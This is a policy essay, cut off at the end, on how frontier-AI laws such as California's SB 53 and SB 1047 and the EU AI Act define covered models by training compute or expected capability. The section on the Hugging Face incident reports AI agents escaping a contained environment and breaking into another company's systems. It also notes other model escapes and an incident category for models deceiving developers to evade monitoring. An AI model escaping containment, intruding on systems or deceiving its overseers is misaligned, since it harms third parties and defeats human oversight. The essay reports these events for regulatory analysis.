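# Defining frontier AI by capability or by training compute: the "could reasonably be expected" test and its difficulties

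## What a legal definition of frontier AI has to do

"Frontier AI" is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, governments have placed duties on the companies that build them, such as reporting large training runs, testing for dangerous abilities and publishing safety plans. A law of this kind has to define the models it covers, and legislators have tried two main types of definition. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation, while a capability threshold covers models that reach a certain level of performance, which somebody has to measure or judge.

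The statutes of California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to define frontier AI, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. The EU's AI Act uses capability, but presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training compute exceeds a set figure. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, at one stage combined a compute threshold with a forecast of capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI paired a description of dangerous capabilities with a provisional compute figure.

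### How developers make these models

The models at issue are foundation models. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53 (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. This covers the model behind a chatbot that writes code, summarises contracts and plans holidays, but not a chess engine.

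Such a model contains a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers in stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the network, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network predicts the data better. For text, the network predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has wide knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond well to users.

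Later training turns the base model into something people can use. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, for instance whether code runs correctly.

The later stages of training used to take little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pretraining compute, though it noted that enhancements after pretraining could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that gains came increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, when "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they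 answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute-threshold regimes, found that every regime attached its duties to training rather than to computation at the time of use.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute thresholds in AI law refer to this total, which is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), though the same letters often appear in measures of speed. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second and would therefore perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

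Nobody tallies the operations one at a time. For most large language models a rule of thumb is enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more.

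Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than four times the EU's figure of 10^25 and a little under half of the 10^26 in the American state laws.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the chips actually reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and, in one worked example, assume an H100 chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. On those assumptions, 20,000 such chips would take about 53 days to train the model above. Under the guidelines, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement.

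The rule of thumb fits "dense" models, in which every parameter is active for every token. In a "sparse" model, only a fraction of the parameters are active for each token, so N should count only those. The rule also covers only the training run it is applied to, so the compute for a long course of reinforcement learning has to be added separately.

### Measuring ability, and what regulators fear

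Capability has no natural unit like the FLOP, so researchers mostly measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks (mathematics problems, science questions, software bugs to fix) used to score models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on that index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. The timing alone doesn't establish the cause, but it is a reason to doubt that capability depends only on the size of the pretraining run.

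Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier. They also call capabilities "jagged", since a model can answer expert science questions but miscount the objects in a picture.

Legislators wrote these laws to address serious harms, not because models had become good at science questions. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping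 the control of its developer or user.

There is already evidence for some of these risks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In security analyses, AI companies also found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

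### Who has duties, and for which models

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) splits the scope of a law into what it regulates, whom, where and from when. A definition of "frontier model" mainly supplies the "what", but the other parts depend on it. Under SB 53, for example, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so changing the definition of the model changes which companies have duties. A "large" frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only large developers must publish a full safety framework.

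*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts whom the governor convened, treats a threshold as a simple decision rule under which cases above a fixed value get more scrutiny than cases below it. Such rules are common in other fields. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important and get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. The cutoff doesn't imply that a bank with $249 billion is sound or that one with $251 billion is about to fail.

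The same goes for AI. A model that meets the definition may turn out to be harmless, and the law requires testing partly to find that out. The European Commission will not exclude a model because of its developer's safeguards. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must go on assessing and mitigating, and the safeguards count towards meeting those duties.

A definition can do this job only if companies and officials can apply it and get the same answer. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that otherwise some companies will comply with rules that don't apply to them, others will break rules unknowingly, and there will be litigation over the scope. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that each element of a definition correspond to something that can be observed or documented. It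 also matters who decides whether an organisation is covered. The California report points to earlier AI policy in New York, where regulated organisations decided this for themselves, and warns that this can lead to widespread "null compliance", in which hardly any organisations decide that they are covered.

### Compute for capability, capability for risk

Legislators care about risk, but training compute is easier for them to measure. Heim and Koessler describe the chain of proxies that links the two. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because a more capable model can do more damage if misused and because people rely on it more. Each link is an imperfect correlation, and the errors add up.

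The links in this chain can fail. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that can only turn speech into text, although it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute the Commission normally looks for in a general-purpose model. The risk from a given capability depends on more than the model, including whether the capability helps defenders as much as attackers, how many people want to misuse it, and how well hospitals or power grids can withstand an attack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance on general benchmarks, but concedes that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly overall.

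Regulators could also set limits on risk directly, as they do in some industries. American aviation rules, for example, say that failures which would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) find this approach right in principle but premature for AI, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They would use compute as a first filter, capability as the main trigger for extra safety measures, and risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds. Capability is more relevant than compute but harder to measure, and risk is more relevant still but even harder to measure.

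A proxy may also become less reliable once legal duties depend on it, because developers then have a reason to manipulate it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* raises this concern about compute thresholds in particular. Heim and Koessler reply that compute is fairly hard to game because, with a given set of methods, using less of it produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can deliberately lower a benchmark score without making the model much less useful. That seems right about deliberate evasion, but it doesn't address the slower problem that methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

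### Covering too much and missing too much

A definition can cover models that don't need regulation or leave out models that do. Lawyers call these failures over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and Schuett traces each to a legal principle. Over-inclusion violates proportionality, the rule in EU law that public action should go no further than its purpose requires. Under-inclusion makes the law ineffective.

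Over-inclusion makes developers pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports on models that pose nothing close to a catastrophic risk, which the Center for Data Innovation calls a "compliance tax". It also spreads regulators' attention thinner. Under-inclusion does no harm until something goes wrong with a model the law doesn't cover. California's legislators knowingly accepted some under-inclusion in SB 53. In the bill's opening findings, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and they leave that problem to future legislation.

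A lower compute threshold covers more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones, and a higher threshold covers fewer of both. If compute is a poor proxy for risk, a definition can include the big transcription model and still miss a small model that is skilled at hacking. Changing the threshold reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other, so fixing both requires a measure more closely tied to the risk.

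How much error is acceptable in a definition depends on the duties it triggers. If a developer only has to notify the regulator, wrongly covering a model creates some paperwork. If the developer has to hold back a product, the same mistake may badly hurt its business that year. Heim and Koessler therefore attach light, reversible duties to crude measures and reserve more burdensome ones for models identified by closer testing.

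### Before training, before release, after release

The California report uses "determination time" for the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable, and this timing constrains the choice of definition.

Before training, the developer has a plan and a budget but no model, so it can estimate compute from the plan but cannot run a benchmark. Yet some duties only make sense this early, such as protecting the model's weights from theft during training. Under the EU's rules, developers should therefore estimate their compute before the main pretraining run begins and, if the estimate crosses the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate falls short, they should keep monitoring the total.

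Before release, people can test the trained model, so a capability threshold becomes workable and can govern whether and how the developer releases it. SB 53's transparency report is due at this stage, before or together with deployment. But this stage is too late for any duty about how the developer trains the model, and the company may already be using it internally.

After a model is released, there is evidence that laboratory tests can't provide, such as the number of users and any accidents. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The model may also change after release, as its developer trains it further or others connect it to new tools. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run onwards, so the developer's own later training counts towards its total training compute.

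Developers would like to know early whether a law applies to them, and California has written that preference into SB 53. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider how well a person can tell before training or deployment whether the law will apply, and aim for earlier answers where possible. A compute threshold serves this aim well. A capability threshold can be applied before training only by forecasting what the model will be able to do, and SB 1047's drafters had such a forecast in mind when they wrote "could reasonably be expected".

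## Defining a frontier model by training compute

Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition does not refer to what the model can do, so a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations is not a frontier model even if it outperforms, at every task, a frontier model trained with 1.1 × 10^26.

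The mention of integers is a precaution. Developers mostly train models with floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler point out that this could change, and a law that counted only floating-point operations would then miss the new models.

New York first used a different definition. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a model to imitate a larger one, if the larger model was a frontier model and the compute for the imitator cost more than $5 million. Later amendments removed the cost test and the distillation provision and brought the definition into line with California's. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, follows the same definition. The three states' laws also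 impose similar duties, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

New York widened the RAISE Act by dropping the cost test, which would have exempted more models as computation got cheaper. On the European Commission's assumptions for an H100 chip, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to $112 million, just over the old cost threshold. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the total would be $56 million and the original Act would have exempted the model. New York also dropped the distillation provision, which narrowed the law because a distilled model can gain much of a larger model's ability with a small fraction of the compute.

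### Where the number came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies training a model with more compute than that had to notify the federal government, report how they were protecting the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own definitions, which it had not done when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

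When Biden signed the order, its reporting threshold for general models, 10^26 operations, was just above the training compute of any known model. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes about 14 months.

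Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the autumn of 2024, explains why a regulator might set a compute threshold above the current generation of models. It addresses "anticipated" risks, those from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. If new abilities appear first in the largest models, the regulator can have developers test any model that crosses the threshold. If the tests find nothing dangerous, the regulator raises the threshold and waits for the next generation.

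The states copied the number without the plan for raising it. Companies had already trained models above 10^26 by January 2026, when SB 53's main duties took effect. California's annual review can recommend a new figure, but only the legislature can adopt one.

### Heim and Koessler's case, two years on

In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best available first filter for AI regulation. They gave six reasons: it correlates with risk, it is easy to measure, it is known early, outsiders can check it, developers can't easily evade it, and it doesn't burden small companies. Some of these reasons have proved sounder than others.

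The correlation between training compute and risk rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its training compute grows. Researchers measure these on models built with similar methods. A legal threshold, however, applies to models from different companies and years, and the evidence now counts against using compute to compare them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capability.

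Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and with the same methods a larger run should produce a better model. But a company can now train one of the best models in the world with less than 10^26 operations, so the threshold can miss models it was supposed to cover.

Counting the operations is still easy for the developer. Heim and Koessler admitted that the field had no standard method, but thought the details of counting hardly mattered while compute was growing so fast. They had a point, since at fourfold growth a year, a 30% counting error amounts to about ten weeks of progress, and a developer moving from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations crosses the 10^26 threshold under any method. But if better algorithms let a developer stay near 10^26 for several generations of models, the choice of counting method may determine whether the law applies.

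Developers can still estimate pretraining compute early, because they fix the size of the model and the data set in advance. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to predict, since a developer may continue training for as long as the model keeps improving. A company could start a project expecting to stay below the threshold and find out months later that it won't.

Heim and Koessler argued that companies that rent out computing power could confirm how much a developer had used without seeing how the model works. That remains possible, but the public gets little benefit from it. SB 53's transparency report doesn't have to include a training-compute total, and Kaplan says that outside estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such information to themselves. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding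 up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A regulator with legal powers could demand the records behind a compute total, but journalists and rivals can only estimate it.

Heim and Koessler, discussing evasion, expected general improvements in methods to weaken the threshold only gradually. That assumption now looks less safe. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Developers can also avoid the threshold without intending to. Companies distil large models into small ones because small models are cheaper to run, and the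 small model's compute total is lower as a result.

A compute threshold spares small companies only while computation is expensive. Heim and Koessler expected that falling prices and better algorithms would bring less wealthy developers above a fixed threshold. SB 53 deals with this mainly through a separate revenue test. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but falls below the revenue limit is exempt from the full safety framework, though it must still publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

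### What goes into the total

#### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose Airbnb downloads one of the Qwen models, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes, and fine-tunes it to answer customers' questions. Suppose also that Alibaba used slightly more than 10^26 operations to train the original and that Airbnb adds 10^21, about a hundred-thousandth as many.

SB 53 includes the original training run when counting compute, so the customer-service model appears to be a frontier model. If Airbnb counts as having trained it, Airbnb is a frontier developer. Because its revenue is far above $500 million, it would also be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

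The legislature is very unlikely to have wanted that result, and another clause weighs against it. To be a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the specification for a frontier model. Airbnb's own contribution falls short by a factor of 100,000. But that specification includes the original run, so a lawyer could argue it either way. SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications, whereas the European Commission's guidelines avoid most of the difficulty by setting one. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

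#### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, the larger model (the "teacher") usually produces text from which the smaller one (the "student") learns. That text is a form of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has generated. Using the rule of thumb of 2 operations per parameter for each generated token and 6 for each training token, take a teacher with 1 trillion parameters that its developer trained on 20 trillion tokens. It writes 5 trillion tokens, and a student with 100 billion parameters trains on them:

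| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) | 3 × 10^24 |
| Generating the data | 2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^12) | 1 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The student's own training compute is 3% of the threshold. Including the compute used to generate its training data raises the total to 13%, and including the teacher's training compute raises it to 133%.

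A recital in the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory notes at the head of the law, counts synthetic data generation towards training compute. SB 53 doesn't mention it. Its phrase "other material modifications" might cover it, but the phrase describes changes to an existing model, and the student may be a new one.

If all of a teacher model's compute counted towards its students, a small model that summarises emails on a phone would be a frontier model whenever its teacher was. A developer can also distil a competitor's model by collecting its answers over the internet, without being able to know how much compute the competitor used. The $5 million floor in the original RAISE Act was a compromise that excluded cheap students and covered expensive ones. No American state law now has a similar floor.

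#### Reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute. They gave three reasons: scaling-law research related performance to pretraining compute, fine-tuning used too little compute to matter, and re-measuring a model each time someone adjusted it would be impractical. In the major models they knew of, fine-tuning used at most about 14% as much compute as pretraining. The second reason has weakened as developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning, and California includes that compute in its count.

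People can disagree about which computation counts as training. Suppose a model writes ten attempts at a problem for each one the developer uses to adjust the parameters. For each token the developer uses, the model generates ten, at about 2 operations per parameter each, and learning from the one token takes about 6 more. The total is about 26 operations per parameter, of which 20 went into writing attempts, so a developer that counted only the learning step would report less than a quarter of the total. People can also disagree about whether to count the checker that scores the attempts, which may itself be a large model, and any earlier runs that the developer abandoned but used to improve the final one.

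Counting later training also means that a model can become a frontier model after its release. Suppose a model takes 7 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. Its total at release is 9 × 10^25, so the law does not cover it. Six months later the developer trains it further with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and the law now applies. Heim and Koessler's worry about constant re-measurement is relevant here, though a developer with ordinary records of its training runs should be able to keep a running total.

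#### Computation when the model runs

The computation a model uses after training can change what it achieves, but none of these laws counts it. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for a million tokens, it uses about 2 × 10^17, a thousand times as many, and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong.

The compute used to run a model is hard to count because it depends on the user. One customer asks for a recipe, and another leaves the same model working on a software project all weekend. Under a law that specified a fixed number of tokens per task, such as a million, regulators could test what the model can do with that amount, but this would be a test of capability under set conditions rather than a count of training operations.

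### How many models cross the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as large training runs become cheaper and more common. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reached a similar conclusion by forecasting how much compute the world would devote to training and how developers would divide it among models. They expected between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. They also considered a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The number of new models above that threshold would stay at roughly 14 to 16 a year.

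These forecasts have errors in both directions. Epoch AI warns that its figures are probably too low once a threshold is well behind the frontier, because its data set concentrates on notable models and many ordinary ones go undocumented. But Kaplan has said that outsiders overestimated Claude's training compute, which suggests that some models on such lists belong below the threshold. Both forecasts were also made before Anthropic showed how much a developer could do with less than 10^26.

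A law can cover many models without being over-inclusive. If 200 models can give expert help with a weapon, the law should cover all 200. But a 10^26-FLOP model of 2030 may be well behind the best of its time, with abilities that hundreds of other models have had for years and that society has learned to handle. The compliance burden depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models, since a developer can write one safety framework for all its frontier models. However, the developer has to prepare a transparency report for each new model, and Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

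### Frontier models below the line

The concern that a compute threshold will cover too many models is mostly about the future, but the threshold has already missed models it should cover. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 doesn't treat them as frontier models, even though some of them were among the best available.

A company can still have duties under SB 53 when one of its models falls below the threshold. Anthropic is a frontier developer if any of its training runs has passed 10^26 operations, and that status brings some duties. But the transparency report is required only for new frontier models and substantially changed versions of them, and the safety framework applies only to the developer's frontier models. Neither requirement covers a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, though Anthropic may choose to publish safety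 information about it. A company whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53, however capable those models were.

Kaplan's disclosure is limited evidence. Anthropic gave no totals by model, so outsiders cannot tell which models fell below the threshold, or whether some would exceed it if the count included compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model. Kaplan was also describing one company's releases in one year, and other developers may use more compute for similar results.

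Still, Anthropic knows its own training runs, and a counting error is unlikely to reverse a claim about "most" of them. Kaplan made the remark about compute while discussing whether developers could use a different measure, pretraining loss, to limit the pace of progress, so it wasn't part of a campaign against SB 53's threshold. His remark is the most direct evidence so far that a 10^26 threshold misses frontier models.

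### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a contained environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. California told reporters that the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. The phrase more likely refers to the law's definition of a reportable incident than to its training-compute threshold.

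SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

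A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage does not meet any of the first three parts of the definition. Only the fourth could plausibly apply, and it requires both deception of the developer and evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. An AI system can therefore escape its test environment and attack another company without the incident meeting the definition, whatever the system's training compute.

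In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, published recommendations for updating the law. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments, and proposes expanding incident reporting. The proposals would also shorten the deadline for reports from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Neither account lists a lower compute threshold among the main proposals.

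The compute threshold could also have excluded the case. Every part of the definition of a critical safety incident requires a frontier model, so an incident involving a model below 10^26 operations would not have had to be reported, even if people had been hurt. The state's answer does not establish whether the OpenAI models were above the threshold. The narrow definition of an incident was enough to exclude the case, and there is no public evidence that the compute threshold excluded it too.

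The history of SB 1047 supports this reading. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that the governor had been wrong to veto the earlier bill in favour of a narrower law. The final version of SB 1047 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a $100 million cost test. But it required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been injured, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. If SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident, it would have done so because of this broader reporting duty. Lowering SB 53's threshold to 10^25, as some now propose, would therefore not make a similar incident reportable unless the legislature also changed the definition of an incident.

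### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds use compute as the first of two stages, to pick out models for closer testing, and don't claim that it measures danger. A large but harmless model therefore undergoes some tests and then goes on sale as planned. Transformer argues that critics who want to judge models by their actual risks have overlooked the cost of assessing those risks. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, thousands of those tests would find nothing, and only the largest companies could afford them.

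Other simple filters also have faults. The number of users is known only after release, which is too late, and Transformer considers money spent a poorer guide to performance than compute. Transformer also doubts that a company would hide a training run, because that would mean spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lying to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught.

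This is a convincing argument against testing every model for everything, but it is less convincing about the models that the filter misses. The second stage can clear a harmless model that exceeds the compute threshold, but it cannot catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because that model is never tested. The threshold should therefore be low enough to miss very few dangerous models. In 2024, Transformer could assume that the best language models were consistently those with the most training compute. Anthropic's disclosure shows that by 2026 this was no longer a safe assumption at 10^26.

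General benchmarks offer another option besides compute and full danger testing. Developers routinely run them on new models, at far less expense than a serious study of whether a model can help build a weapon. A strong benchmark result could bring a model into the second stage even when its compute total is low. Transformer was open to something similar. To catch capable models that fall below a compute line, it suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model. Another option it suggested was to cover any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the line, as drafts of SB 1047 had done. It called this last option "a bit of a fudge" but thought it worth having.

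## The "could reasonably be expected" clause in California's SB 1047

The version of SB 1047 that Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024 covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to perform about as well as a very large model of 2024 (the "expectation clause"). Transformer called this provision "a bit of a fudge". The drafters rewrote it in March, changing which models it covered, and the Assembly removed it on 5 June.

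Before training a covered model, a developer that could not rule out dangerous abilities had to protect the model's weights from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests. Politico Pro's Eric He (2024) reported in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* that the penalty was 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for each later one.

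### The February draft

Wiener's original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance on benchmarks commonly used" for leading foundation models, as determined by "industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations". Finally, it covered models that fell "below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but had "otherwise similar general capability".

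The earliest draft covered models that fell short on one benchmark. The drafters probably wanted to close a loophole, since a developer whose model matched the best ones on everything except, say, a mathematics test could otherwise argue that the bill didn't cover it. But they never set a "relevant threshold" for any benchmark, so developers had no score to compare with their own.

Eric He described this last provision as covering models below the 10^26 threshold that had a similar general capability. The provision actually set its threshold as a benchmark score rather than an amount of compute, but the practical result was much the same. Under the February draft, a model of any size could be a covered model if it was capable enough.

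The words "in 2024" caused a different problem because, read literally, they limited the plain compute test to models trained that year. A model trained with 10^27 operations in 2025 would have been covered only if it met the expected-performance test.

### The March rewrite

The revised bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered on 2 April no longer contained the provision about missing a single benchmark or the reference to standard-setting organisations. The expectation clause had also been rewritten, and its wording stayed the same until June. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 5 June, shows the old clause struck out beside its replacement.

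The deleted clause covered a model if its training compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained using more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers were to assess performance with "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading foundation models.

The phrase "in 2024" also remained in the plain compute test, but by accident. According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the April hearing, the drafters had meant to delete it and Wiener had agreed to do so. In the California Legislature's text of 16 April, the year appears only in the expectation clause.

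| Version | Compute test | Performance test | Cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Expected "similar performance", or similar general capability despite one low benchmark score | None |
| 20 March | More than 10^26 operations, with "in 2024" left in by mistake | Enough compute to expect "similar or greater performance" than a 10^26 model of 2024 | None |
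| May, as the Senate passed it | More than 10^26 operations in any year | Same as in March | None |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations | None | More than $100 million |

Up to May, a model was a covered model if it met either the compute test or the performance test. From June, it had to meet both the compute test and the cost test.

### Why the drafters wanted it

Wiener defended the 10^26 figure to the committee as a line just above the largest models yet trained. Safety testing suggested that those models lacked hazardous abilities but showed warning signs, so he thought it prudent to start testing at the next step up. He also argued that a model's average performance depends predictably on its training compute, although performance on any single task is harder to predict.

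But as training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same performance. If they came to need only a tenth as much, a plain 10^26 threshold would miss a model trained with a little over 10^25 operations, even though it was as capable as a 10^26 model of 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, people had already raised concerns that gains in training efficiency would soon make the 10^26 figure inadequate. The drafters included the expectation clause to keep models powerful enough to cause critical harm within the law, without the legislature having to pass a new number each time methods improved.

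The drafters were right about the problem, as Kaplan's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models later showed. The expectation clause would almost certainly have covered the frontier models that a plain threshold of 10^26 operations misses, because they were far better than anything a developer could have trained with that much compute in 2024.

### The May wording, phrase by phrase

#### "Computing power sufficiently large that"

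These words made the biggest difference because, from March onwards, the expectation of a certain level of performance had to be based on the amount of compute. In February, it could be based on anything.

The May wording gave small developers some protection. Suppose a start-up trains a small model on thousands of questions like those in the popular benchmarks, and the model gets excellent scores. The model might be covered under the February wording, but it would not be under the May wording, because nobody would expect such scores from so little compute.

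However, the performance to expect from an amount of compute depends on the training method and data set, and the drafters didn't specify whose to assume. Suppose that by 2026 most developers need 3 × 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, but one company has found a better method and needs only 10^25. If it trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, that is enough compute to expect a match using the company's own methods but not using the industry's usual ones, so the clause applies only if the company's methods are assumed. The reverse happens if a less skilled developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train on poor data and gets a weak model. The clause would then cover the model under the industry's usual methods but not under the developer's own.

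The company's own methods seem the better choice, because the purpose was to keep up with improvements in efficiency. But a regulator could apply the usual methods far more easily, since it would not need to know any company's trade secrets.

Many readers overlooked the link to compute. Even the California Senate Judiciary Committee left out the words about computing power when it summarized the bill, describing a covered model as one that "can reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks. Much of the public argument that spring was also about a pure capability threshold, which the bill no longer contained.

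#### "Could reasonably be expected"

The drafters did not specify who had to hold the expectation or how probable the outcome had to be. The expectation could be that of the developer, a typical expert, or a judge looking back years later. A developer that sees a 30% chance of matching the 2024 standard perhaps "could" expect to match it, though few people would say that it does expect to.

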